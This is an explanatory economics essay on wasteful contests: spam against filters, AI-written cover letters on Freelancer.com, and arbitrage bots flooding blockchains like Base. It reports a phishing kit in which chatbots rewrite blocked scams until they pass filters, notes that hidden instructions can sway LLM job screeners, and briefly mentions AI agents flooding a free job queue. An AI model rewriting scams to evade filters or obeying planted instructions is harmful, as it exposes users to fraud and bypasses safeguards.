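Nobody has yet measured what sellers spend on AI search rankings, but economists have estimated the cost of a similar, older contest between spammers and email providers. Suppose Owen emails his lamp offer to a million strangers. Each recipient's email provider scores how much the message resembles spam and sends it to a junk folder if the score is too high. Owen tampers with this score, the shared measurement, if he writes "1amp" instead of "lamp", and the provider defends it by working on its filter.

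### How spammers and filters adapted to each other

Spam is profitable because sending a message costs almost nothing. In *Spam*, Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008) cite a report that a campaign can make a profit even if only one recipient in 10,000 responds. They also collected estimates that spam made up 7 percent of all email in 2001, 50 percent in 2003 and as much as 90 percent in 2007.

The simplest defence against spam is a blocklist of known spammers. Spammers got round it by forging their addresses and sending spam from other people's computers, which they took over with viruses. Providers also filtered messages by their content. Spammers responded by adding characters to telltale words, turning the text into an image, or sending each person many versions of a message in the hope that one would get through. A provider can stop nearly all spam by accepting mail only from approved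 senders, but then strangers can no longer write to each other.

The United States introduced heavy fines for spam in 2004. Eaton and colleagues doubted that such laws would help much, because spammers can move abroad or hide behind hijacked computers. In January of that year, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, contrasts this prediction with a December 2006 newspaper headline that spam had doubled. Gates was right by one standard, since filters had kept the amount of spam in people's inboxes tolerable, but networks were carrying more of it than ever.

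The contest also changed the spam and email industries. According to Reiley and Rao, the early spammers each ran their own online shop. Specialists later replaced them. Merchants supplied the goods, spammers advertised them, and operators of hijacked computers delivered the messages. A large email provider can spread the cost of a filter over many users, which helped a few companies become the main providers.

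Spammers then took up language models. Researchers at two universities and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI had generated 51 percent of spam in April 2025, and 14 percent of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a business contact (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The study covered only malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, so the true share could be higher if filters miss AI-written emails more often than others. Its lead author, Wei Hao, said that attackers were mainly using AI to correct typos and grammar, not to change their tactics.

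Some newer tools automate the work of getting past spam filters. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a $6,000 kit that tests a fraudulent email against filters and has a chatbot rewrite it until it passes. The kit also removes patterns typical of machine writing. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* explains that blocklists are less useful because attackers rarely use the same file or message twice.

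Even so, spam's share of email is much smaller than it was. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put it at 45 percent for 2025, or about 0.8 spam messages for each non-spam email, compared with nine in 2007 if the 90 percent estimate was right. The two figures come from different sources, and some of the fall may reflect growth in ordinary email rather than a decline in spam.

### What the ratio of 100 to 1 includes

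In 2012, Reiley and Rao estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought in about $200 million a year for spammers and the merchants who advertised through them. The revenue estimate relied on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. The externality ratio, which is the cost to others divided by this revenue, is therefore about 100. The ratio is about a third of that for car theft and at most 1 for pollution from cars.

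The cost figure covers only the United States, while the revenue figure is worldwide, so including the costs to other countries would raise the ratio. The revenue is also gross, and merchants had to buy the goods they sold and pay for delivery, so the cost to others per dollar of profit was higher than $100. An earlier draft of the paper described the $100 as a loss per dollar of profit, but the published version uses gross revenue.

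The cost estimate was cautious, since other authors often cited $50 billion. Reiley and Rao add that the cost would have been much higher without firms' investment in anti-spam technology. Spending on filters is itself a cost of spam, but it can reduce the total.

Calculating a dissipation ratio would require separate figures for what each side spent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a quarter of the $20 billion went on filters and that spammers spent $100 million. Spending on tampering and defence would then total $5.1 billion, about 25 times the spammers' takings. The total could be this high because email providers were protecting their users' time, which was worth far more than the $200 million spammers took in.

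These figures are all out of date. Language models have since made spam cheaper to write, and it now makes up a smaller share of email.

### Why a better filter can increase spam

Suppose a spammer makes $20 on each fake watch sold, before the cost of sending email. One in 1,000 people who receive the message buys a watch, so the spammer must get 1,000 messages past the filter to make one sale. Each message costs a hundredth of a cent to send.

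| Share of messages blocked | Messages sent per sale | Cost of sending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | $0.10 | $19.90 |
| 90% | 10,000 | $1.00 | $19.00 |
| 99% | 100,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 99.5% | 200,000 | $20.00 | $0.00 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | $100.00 | −$80.00 |

As long as the spammer keeps sending, recipients get the same 1,000 messages per sale, while the network carries up to 200 times as many. The spammer gives up only if the filter blocks more than 99.5 percent of messages.

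More persuasive messages raise this threshold. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested fraudulent emails on 7,700 people. Emails that a language model tailored to each person, using information from the web, got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at little extra cost. If tailoring also tripled the sales of watches, the spammer would need 333 deliveries per sale and would keep sending until the filter blocked about 99.8 percent.

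A real spammer can choose how many messages to send each person rather than needing a fixed number of deliveries, and Eaton and colleagues model this choice. A second message is useful only if the filter blocked the first, since nobody buys the product twice. Suppose reaching a person is worth 10 cents on average and a message costs 1 cent. If the filter blocks half of all messages, the first is worth 5 cents, the second 2.5 cents, the third 1.25 cents and the fourth only about 0.6 cents. The spammer therefore sends three, and 1.5 of them arrive on average. The table applies their formula to this case and to one where messages are ten times cheaper.

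| Share blocked | Sent per person at 1 cent | Delivered | Sent per person at 0.1 cents | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.8 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the cheaper messages, a filter that blocks 95 percent leaves each person with more spam than no filter would. (Trading bots on some blockchains similarly submit many speculative transactions in case one is profitable.) However, a better filter always reduces the spammer's profit per person, so the spammer spends less on finding new addresses and writes to fewer people. The total volume can therefore fall even while each person on the list gets more messages.

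In the model, the filter judges every version of a message separately. If the filter recognised all the versions as copies of one message, sending more of them would achieve nothing. Language models make this assumption more realistic, since they can easily write 30 versions with hardly a phrase in common. But a spammer with a kit like the one Udinmwen describes can test versions before sending any, and then needs to send each person only one. Most of the waste would then be computing time, which can't be measured by counting spam messages.

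The article in *Communications of the ACM* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, comparing spammers to fishermen. Anyone can send spam, and each message leaves less of the recipients' attention for the others. A filter blocks messages from all spammers, so any message that gets through reaches a less crowded inbox and has a better chance of a response. This makes sending spam worthwhile again, and new spammers join until the profit is gone.

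The argument also requires that recipients pay more total attention to spam when they get less of it. Suppose their attention is worth $1,000 a day to spammers in total, and messages cost 1 cent each. Under free entry, spammers send 100,000 a day. If a filter then blocks 90 percent and total attention doesn't change, the 10,000 messages that arrive are worth 10 cents each instead of 1 cent. But spammers must send ten messages to deliver one, so the volume stays at 100,000. If getting less spam raised the total value of recipients' attention to $1,500, spammers would send 150,000 messages and 15,000 would arrive. Recipients would still be much better off than without the filter, but the network would carry 50 percent more spam.

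The article notes that spam was growing as filters improved. This is weak evidence, because hijacked computers had also made spam cheaper to send. The later fall in spam's share of email fits Eaton and colleagues' model better, since the model predicts a decline once filters are very good, but too much else changed in the meantime for the fall to confirm the model.

### Charging senders

A charge on each message avoids this problem because it makes extra messages less profitable. In the watch example, each delivered message brings in 2 cents on average. The table shows the charge at which the spammer breaks even and what it would cost an honest person who sends 40 emails a day.

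| Share blocked | Charge per message | Honest sender's daily bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.99 cents | 80 cents |
| 90% | 0.19 cents | 7.6 cents |
| 99% | 0.01 cents | 0.4 cents |

A very low charge is therefore enough when the filter is good, so Eaton and colleagues recommend using both. The charge is a transfer to whoever collects it, so it wastes little in itself. But it also discourages some useful messages, especially those that help the recipient more than the sender, such as a warning to a stranger about a security flaw. Eaton and colleagues also consider charging people to open messages, which would make spam less profitable but would also put off the few recipients who want the product.

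Another proposal is a deposit that the recipient may keep if the message wasted their time. An honest sender would usually get it back. The evidence for all these schemes was theoretical, since nobody had put them into practice when Eaton and colleagues wrote. Hijacked computers are also a problem, because the bill might go to the computer's owner instead of the spammer.

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed discouraging spam by requiring the sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. This needs no payment system, but it would waste honest senders' computing time on every message.

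Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that no puzzle would be both hard enough to stop spammers and easy enough for everyone else. They calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable and to limit spammers who steal computing time from other people's machines. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that many honest senders could not have kept up their normal volume of email with puzzles that hard.

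If each message requires a ten-second puzzle, one computer can send 8,640 messages a day. A club would need more than 11 days to send a newsletter to 100,000 subscribers from one computer, while a spammer with 10,000 hijacked machines could send 86 million messages a day and leave the machines' owners to pay for the electricity.

### Banks, shared filters and fake inboxes

Spammers can quickly replace a blocked address or a lost computer, but their merchants also need a bank that accepts card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods from shops that advertised through spam and traced the payments. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the drugs, imitation goods and software in their data. Pressure on those banks could therefore hurt many spammers at once without burdening honest senders. This evidence is stronger than the evidence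 for postage because it comes from real transactions, but it applies only to spam that sells something, and not to fraud such as password theft, which doesn't require a merchant's bank account.

Of the remedies, large shared filters have been used the longest. When one user reports a message, the provider can block similar ones for everybody. If a filter costs $10 million a year, that is 10 cents per user for a provider with 100 million users, but $1,000 per user for one with 10,000. A shared filter also gives spammers a single target to study, because they can open accounts with the provider and see which of their messages arrive.

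The article in *Communications of the ACM* regards this feedback as a basic mistake, because defenders spend heavily to learn how to recognise spam and spammers then get the results for free. It proposes that providers mislead spammers by creating large numbers of fake email accounts, some of which would reply to spam. If half of the addresses on the watch seller's list were fake, each sale would take twice as many messages, so a filter would need to block only 99 percent of them, rather than 99.5 percent, to remove the profit.

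This remedy works by deliberately increasing waste. If it drives spammers out, total waste falls, but if they respond with better tools for spotting fake accounts, both sides spend more than before. Language models could make the fake replies more convincing, but they could also help spammers tell them from real ones. Reiley and Rao warn more generally that anti-spam proposals often overlook how well spammers adapt.

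### When anyone can write a good cover letter

Job applicants also compete for strangers' attention, and language models have made their messages easier to write too. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 programming jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the website added its own tool for writing letters in April 2023. Employers could not see which applicants used this tool.

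Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it addressed the particular job. Letters nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, employers valued a letter one standard deviation better than average as much as a price cut of about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, that had fallen to $15.

Employers had good reason to change their minds. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters. Among workers who were hired, each extra point on the letter's score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the score no longer predicted that outcome. Time spent on the application still did, but employers can't see it. Among letters written with the website's tool, those that took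 longer scored lower.

The letters' scores varied more than before, and the average rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 11.9 for letters written with the tool. But employers could no longer learn much about a worker from the differences. The letters had been informative because they took effort, even though workers spent less than a minute and a half on each one on average.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the letters. Employers in the model could still see prices, reviews and other details in workers' profiles.

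| | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning price | −5% |
| Workers' total gains | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | less than +1% |
| Total gains | −1% |

Able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs and can't compete on price alone. The most able workers with the highest costs lose 24 percent of their hires. Profiles help them little, since the details employers can see explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Employers lose hardly anything, because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire. A measurement can therefore lose most of its value to able workers without much effect on the people who use it.

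These results come from a simulation, not a count of who lost work after 2022. The small fall in total gains also depends on the assumption that the applicant pool stays the same size. In the data, the number of applicants per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63.

### Did cheaper letters save effort?

In the simulation, writing costs nothing, so all the effort is saved. The records suggest otherwise. The average time spent on an application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, but the number of applications rose so much that the total time per job appears to have increased:

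| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Minutes per application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Total minutes per job | 43 | 68 |

The totals are rough because Galdin and Silbert could measure the time for only about 70 percent of applications, and the later average comes from the last four months of the data. Workers who apply automatically may spend almost no time. The rise in applications may also have other causes, such as a shortage of work elsewhere. Still, the pattern resembles Tullock's lottery with tickets that take less effort to get.

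Job applications waste little compared with spam. At an assumed $10 an hour, the applicants for one job together spent about $7 worth of time before ChatGPT and $11 after it, while the average winning price was around $110. The dissipation ratio would be higher than these figures imply, because the prize is only the price minus the winner's cost of doing the work. Even so, losing the information in application letters probably mattered more than the wasted time. Spam filters still separate most spam from ordinary email, at great expense, whereas employers found it cheaper to stop relying on letters.

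Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers also looked at more applications per job, about 17 in the later period compared with 12 before. The model leaves out the time this takes. On LinkedIn, a much larger jobs website, applications rose by 45 percent in a year, according to a 2025 news report cited by Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) in *Signaling in the Age of AI*.

### Who gains from the writing tool

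Cui and colleagues also studied Freelancer.com, using eight months of data, including 5 million letters, from around the launch of the site's writing tool. They measured tailoring by counting the keywords a letter shared with the job description. After the launch, the link between tailoring and a reply from the employer weakened by 51 percent, and the link between tailoring and an offer weakened by 79 percent. The tool had written only 17 percent of the letters, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so a well-tailored letter became weaker evidence even when the applicant had written it.

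Using the tool seems to have raised a worker's chance of a reply from about 7 percent to 10.6 percent, though the statistical evidence is weak. The benefit faded after two months, as would be expected if employers gradually learned to discount the letters. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring. This is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the hiring rate falls by only 1.5 percent but which workers are hired changes a great deal.

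Weaker writers improved most with the tool, which narrowed the differences between applicants. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models also improved mainly the weaker letters, but this did not lead to more interviews. They improved standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that some applicants used language models, they placed more value on good letters written by humans.

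AI need not hide ability. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a discussion published by empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that the effect depends on who benefits most from AI. If better workers also get better results from a language model, their letters could stand out more than before. Cui and colleagues found a hint of this. Most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no change, but good writers tended to spend longer editing it, and workers got more offers when they edited more.

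### What employers use instead

Employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on workers' past reviews. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation one standard deviation better was worth as much to employers as a price cut of $28 before ChatGPT and $46 afterwards. Reviews are harder to produce than letters, but relying on them makes it harder for able newcomers to get a first job, and newcomers sent a fifth of the applications in the later period. It also increases the incentive to fake a good rating, as Owen did for his lamp.

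Larger employers face the same problem with more applicants. They may get 250 or more for one position, according to an economist in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. Many will want software to do some of the sorting. But if a language model reads the letters, applicants can tamper with its judgement with the same methods sellers use on AI search engines, including hidden instructions.

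Interviews give screening software evidence that is harder to fake than a written application. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which some of 70,000 job applicants spoke to an AI interviewer and the others to a human. Human recruiters made the decisions in both cases. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 17 percent more workers who were still in the job after a month. This suggests that AI can collect useful information about applicants, but the experiment did not test what happens when applicants let another AI answer for them.

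A more direct test is to pay for a sample of the work. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin's suggestion that an employer could hire someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Trying out three workers on a $108 job would cost about $32, of which $22 would pay for duplicate work. That is a lot for a small job, but employers in Galdin and Silbert's model value a worker near the top of the range $97 more than one near the bottom. The sample is still useful if an applicant completes it with a language model, since the applicant can use the model for the rest of the job too.

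## Trading bots: a contest whose waste can be counted

Trading bots on public blockchains leave far more records of their effort than spammers or job applicants do. When a bot tries to win a prize and fails, the blockchain still records the attempt and its fee, and anyone can count them. The bots are racing rather than tampering, since they don't falsify any score or signal. But they pay for their attempts whether they win or lose, so the records are evidence of what happens when many programs compete for the same prize.

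### Why bots send transactions blindly

A blockchain is a record of payments and trades shared by many computers. It grows by adding blocks, which are batches of transactions in a fixed order. Base, a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum network, adds a block every two seconds. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the record has to carry out every transaction. Gas is the unit of this computation, and a transaction's sender pays a fee equal to the gas used times the current gas price.

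The bots make money from arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it costs more. Many exchanges on a blockchain are programs, called pools, that hold two kinds of digital token and raise a token's price when somebody buys it. Suppose a customer's purchase pushes a token from $1.00 to $1.02 in one pool. A bot can buy the token for $1.00 in a second pool and sell it in the first. This brings the two prices back together, which is mildly useful to other traders, but one bot is enough to do it, and bots that arrive later find no profit left.

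Base hides orders until it publishes the block, to stop bots from trading ahead of customers. This also means that a bot can't see an order coming and send a single transaction to follow it. *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (Flashbots, 2025) explains that a bot that waits for the block is too late, because a rival's transaction in the same block has already taken the profit. (MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from where a transaction is placed in the sequence.) Bots therefore send transactions before they know of any price gap. Each transaction checks prices in up to dozens of pools, trades if it finds a gap and otherwise stops. The bot pays a fee either way, but the profit from one successful trade can cover the fees for hundreds of failed attempts.

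Fees are higher on Ethereum itself, and bots there can work out a trade before they send it. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* that 96 percent of arbitrage bots' transactions with pools on Ethereum ended in a trade, compared with 6 percent on Base.

### How many attempts fail

Flashbots, which builds transaction-ordering systems, examined a bot on Base that failed about 350 times for each success. The bot used roughly 130 million gas per successful arbitrage, while a simple arbitrage between two pools can use as little as 200,000. On OP Mainnet (also called Optimism), a similar network, such bots used about 57 percent of the gas and paid about 9 percent of the fees.

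The examples from that bot are probably not typical. The failed transaction that Flashbots dissects used 2.6 million gas, about seven times the bot's average per attempt. The successful one earned $0.12, but 130 million gas would have cost nearly $2 at the median gas price Solmaz and colleagues report for bots on Base in early 2025, assuming one ether (the currency of the fees) was worth $3,000. Unless the bot was losing money or paying far less than others, its successes must usually have earned much more than $0.12.

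Flashbots also had an interest in the conclusion, because its article promotes an auction it was developing. However, estimates by Solmaz and colleagues support its gas figures. They estimate that arbitrage bots used 55 percent of gas on Optimism and 51 percent on Base in the first quarter of 2025. Their estimates of the bots' share of fees, 17 and 23 percent, are higher than Flashbots' estimates, probably in part because they include successful trades, which tend to pay more.

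The fullest count comes from Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*. Between June 2025 and February 2026, they found 986 million failed attempts on Base and 21 million successes, or 46 failures per success. The average hides a large difference between types of bot:

| When the bot looks for a price gap | Successes | Failures per success | Fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | 7.7 million | 3 | $0.29 |
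| Before sending, with a price check on arrival | 8.8 million | 3 | $0.14 |
| After sending | 4.9 million | 192 | $0.76 |

The dollar figures again assume $3,000 per ether. Bots that searched after sending made 23 percent of the successful trades and 95 percent of the failed attempts.

Estimates of the share of Base's capacity used by such bots range from about a fifth to more than half. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) measured this share over two and a half years in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, which helps explain the range.

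| Source | Period | What it counts | Share of Base's gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | February 2025 | Transactions that check prices at least four times and move no tokens | 56% |
| Solmaz and colleagues | January to March 2025 | All transactions by arbitrage bots | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | May to June 2025 | All transactions by bots that mostly fail | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues | Late November 2025 | The same | 27% |
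| Wu and Öz | June 2025 to February 2026 | Failed attempts by bots that succeeded at least once | 21% |

Much of the difference comes from the dates. Using the same method for both periods, Wang and colleagues get more than 50 percent in early 2025 and about 10 percent a year later. The estimates also count different bots. Wang and colleagues include only the largest each month, and Wu and Öz leave out bots that never succeeded, so both may underestimate the total.

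### How many attempts a dollar attracts

The model by Wang and colleagues assumes free entry, the condition under which contestants in Tullock's lottery together spend as much as the prize is worth. Suppose a price gap worth $1 appears at a random point in a block, and bots have sent S attempts in random order. The first attempt after the gap appears wins the dollar. With three attempts, the gap is equally likely to appear before the first, between the first and second, between the second and third, or after the third. Nobody wins in the last case. In general, somebody wins with probability S/(S+1), so each attempt earns $1/(S+1) on average. If an attempt costs c dollars, bots keep sending more until 1/(S+1) = c, which gives S = 1/c − 1.

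The last column below assumes that each attempt costs the network's computers 0.2 cents in total.

| Fee per attempt | Attempts | Total fees | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 99 | $0.99 | 19.8 cents |
| 2 cents | 49 | $0.98 | 9.8 cents |
| 10 cents | 9 | $0.90 | 1.8 cents |
| 50 cents | 1 | $0.50 | 0.2 cents |

The number of attempts grows without limit as the fee approaches zero, which may be why Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue where requests were free.

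At fees of 10 cents or less, bots spend at least 90 percent of the prize. But Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026) point out in *Timing Games* that the fees can be revenue for the sequencer, the operator that orders transactions. To that extent the fees are a transfer, and the real loss is the computing. Raising the fee from 1 cent to 10 cents barely changes what the bots pay in total but removes nine-tenths of the computing. A dissipation ratio based on fees would miss nearly all of this improvement.

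Theorists disagree about whether a few bots waste as much as many do. In the model by Mazorra and colleagues, each bot chooses how many attempts to send and when. An attempt sent just before a rival's takes almost everything the rival's attempt would have won, so a tiny advantage is decisive, much as in an all-pay auction. Even two bots make no profit on average, and with a $1 prize and a 1-cent fee they send between 99 and 100 attempts.

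*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) models the race as Tullock's lottery instead. Traders send identical copies of a transaction, each copy arrives after a random delay, and the earliest wins. If the delays are exponentially distributed, a trader's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies. Two traders would then send only 50 copies between them and keep half of the dollar as profit.

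The disagreement matters in practice because Flashbots found that two operators were responsible for more than 80 percent of the spam on Base. More competition between operators would increase the waste if the lottery model is right, but under the timing model two operators are already wasting about as much as possible.

The bots' profits could help settle the question. The averages that Wu and Öz report imply that bots on Base paid about 2,400 ether in fees over the nine months, or roughly $7 million. Dividing this by the bots' trading profits before fees would give a ratio of fees to prize. Wang and colleagues calculated daily arbitrage profits on Base, but used them to show that profits grow roughly in proportion to customers' trading. The ratio would still leave out what the bots' owners spend on servers and programmers.

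Bots enter and leave much as the theory assumes, and owners have good reason to switch off a bot that loses money. When two new tokens went on sale in September 2025, the number of bots searching blindly on Base rose from 30 to 50 a week to 220. Of the 504 that Wu and Öz counted over four weeks, 464 appeared only in those weeks, and they sent about 106 million failed attempts. As trading in the new tokens became routine, bots that choose their trades in advance took over most of it.

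### Who uses extra capacity?

If a block is full, spam also pushes up the gas price and drives away some ordinary users. The table applies Wang and colleagues' equations to their numerical example, in which, without bots, users would fill 1,080 units of capacity at the lowest permitted price.

| Capacity | Used by ordinary users | Used by bots | Users' share of the last 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
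| 1,000 | 921 | 79 | 73% |
| 1,100 | 984 | 116 | 63% |
| 1,200 | 1,034 | 166 | 50% |
| 1,300 | 1,071 | 229 | 37% |
| 1,400 | 1,080 | 250 | 9% |

Bots take a growing share of each added unit of capacity until, at 1,330 units, everyone willing to pay the lowest price has a place. Any capacity beyond that stays empty. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a network stop expanding once too little of the next unit would go to users. If the minimum acceptable share is half, the network in this example should stop at 1,150 units.

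Flashbots is more pessimistic and calls MEV the dominant limit to scaling blockchains. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased its capacity by 11 million gas per second, and bots used almost all of the increase. But ordinary use began to grow again soon afterwards. In the model, spam's share levels off if capacity grows in step with users' demand. With ten times as many users in the example above, bots would take about 20 percent of the gas used, up from 19 percent.

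Base's history broadly fits the model. In March 2024, an upgrade to Ethereum made networks like Base much cheaper to run, and Base then raised its capacity in stages. By June 2025, the gas used by spam had grown 184-fold and all other gas use had grown 11.4-fold. Spam grew by such a large factor partly because it started small. If spam made up 37 percent of gas use by then, as it did on average in the month before June 18, it must have started at about 4 percent.

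On June 18, 2025, Base cut its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34 percent and other use by 24 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their model because spam fell by a larger percentage. But other use fell by a larger amount. For every 100 units of gas used before the cut, spam fell by about 13 units and other use by about 15.

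Other events may also explain part of the decline. Wu and Öz found that blind searchers were already leaving in the second half of June, probably because a boom in AI-themed tokens was ending. On July 7, within the 30 days, Base changed how it orders transactions.

### What happened when Base raised its minimum price

In December 2025, Base introduced a minimum gas price, which it then raised four times. Prices are in gwei, or billionths of an ether. Wang and colleagues compared the period after each step with an equally long period before it:

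| New minimum price | Change in spam | Change in other use | Spam's share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 gwei | −40% | +9% | 27% → 17% |
| 0.0005 gwei | −55% | +19% | 23% → 10% |
| 0.001 gwei | +104% | −6% | 6% → 12% |
| 0.002 gwei | +48% | −6% | 10% → 15% |
| 0.005 gwei | −20% | −3% | 12% → 10% |

Between October 2025 and February 2026, average daily spam fell by 28 percent. From March to June 2026, spam mostly accounted for less than 10 percent of gas.

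A minimum gas price, like a charge on email, costs the most for senders with the most failed attempts. At 0.005 gwei and $3,000 per ether, an ordinary trade that uses 200,000 gas costs at least 0.3 cents. A bot that fails 192 times per success, at 400,000 gas per attempt, must earn more than $1.15 per success to cover its failures. Wu and Öz found that bots that failed often and made small trades were the most likely to disappear, while some that failed just as often survived because their trades were large.

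The comparisons cannot show how much of the fall the minimum price caused. Arbitrage was busy in October and quiet in late December, so spam might have fallen anyway. The rebound in January and February coincided with a new burst of arbitrage opportunities, and might have been larger without the price increases. The second row of the table also repeats part of the first, because its "before" period begins more than three weeks before Base had any minimum. Finally, Base acted when people were already complaining publicly about spam, and unusually high levels often fall without intervention.

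A few operators can also distort the totals. Arbitrum, another low-cost network, doubled its minimum price in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, spam fell by 23 percent and other use by 16 percent. But within weeks of the change, spam had risen above its old level, and three short-lived bots produced 45 percent of February's total. An analyst who used data only through February could have concluded that the higher price had failed. A network could get a clearer answer by switching between two minimum prices on randomly chosen days.

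### Changing the order of transactions

Base's change of July 7, 2025 divided each two-second block into slices of 200 milliseconds. Transactions that check many pools use a lot of gas and may not fit into the small early slices, so they tend to lose to lighter ones. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before and after the change. The number of bots that searched blindly fell from 782 to 157, but their total failed attempts rose by 3 percent, because the remaining bots sent more than four times as many each. The number of bots was therefore a very misleading measure of the waste. The share of gas that these attempts used fell later, as a few of the heaviest bots stopped or cut back.

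Another approach is to put the transactions with the highest fees first. In the model by Wang and colleagues, this reduces spam if enough of the block is in high demand, because bots then have to pay more for early places. If only a small part of the block is in high demand, bots can crowd into the cheap places at the end. On Base, which orders transactions roughly by fee, the first half of each block contained 42 percent of the spam. This shows that bots prefer cheaper places, but not that ordering by fee reduces the number of bots.

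Solmaz and colleagues suspect that ordering transactions by fee may encourage spam. A bot can deliberately offer a low fee to land near the end of the block, then profit from the price gaps left by earlier trades. Arbitrum handled transactions in order of arrival, and arbitrage bots used only 7 percent of its gas in early 2025. But Arbitrum also had a minimum price, much shorter blocks and no increase in capacity, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ordering. By late 2025, spam's share was higher on Arbitrum than on Base on most days.

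A network can also sell priority directly. Since April 2025, Arbitrum has held a second-price auction for each minute, and the winner's transactions get a 200-millisecond head start. In theory, traders who lose the auction send fewer copies because they are less likely to arrive first.

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks for two months before and after the auctions began. Repeated transactions fell on Arbitrum relative to the others, and its revenue from auctions and failed attempts rose. Their estimates for Arbitrum alone imply a fall of 36 to 44 percent in repeated transactions. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a change in the whole market would also have affected the other networks. But another change on Arbitrum that spring could have had the same effect. The count covers only identical transactions sent within two seconds, so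 a bot could avoid being counted by varying its transactions slightly.

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) found less encouraging results over a longer period in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, which analysed records up to April 2026. Three entities had won 99.74 percent of the auctions, about 30 percent of the transactions sent with priority had failed, and auction revenue had steadily declined. Both studies could be right, since the first covers only two months of auctions.

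A head start also doesn't reveal which trades are coming, so the winner may still have to guess. Flashbots proposes an auction to address this. Bots would run inside protected hardware, where they could see customers' orders but not trade ahead of them, and would bid for the place right behind an order. They might still bid nearly the full value of the price gap, but with one transaction instead of hundreds. Solmaz and colleagues doubt that this would be easy, because bots might flood the auction with speculative bids, and short blocks leave little time to hold an auction. Flashbots concedes that an auction limits how short blocks can be.

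A minimum price is much simpler. It requires no bidding or special hardware, and a network can combine it with an auction. But the bots still lack the information they need, so those with valuable enough trades will keep guessing.

### Speed races on stock exchanges

Stock traders run similar races. When a share's price jumps on one exchange, offers to sell it elsewhere still show the old price for a moment, and fast traders race to accept them before the sellers can cancel them. Capponi and Zhu report that Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found such races happen about once a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. That is about 500 races per share over a trading day of eight and a half hours.

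These figures show how often traders race but not what they spend on it. On a stock exchange, sending and cancelling an order costs nothing, and the trader with the fastest equipment usually wins. Traders therefore invest in private cables, microwave links and computers in the exchange's building, and they keep the sums secret. On networks like Arbitrum, random delays make small differences in speed less useful, so traders send more copies of each transaction and pay a visible fee for each one that fails. The dissipation ratio is therefore much harder to estimate for stock exchanges than for these networks.

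Budish and colleagues proposed in 2015 that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, collecting orders for a short time and then executing them together at a single price. If an exchange did this every tenth of a second, a trader who was 10 millionths of a second faster than a rival would benefit only when the deadline fell between their two orders, about once in 10,000 races. A block on Base also collects orders for a short time, but the network executes them one after another at changing prices, so a transaction's place within the block still matters.

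Exchanges may resist such a change, because they earn money by selling fast connections. Capponi and Zhu suggest that exchanges could auction head starts instead, as Arbitrum does, and keep the proceeds.
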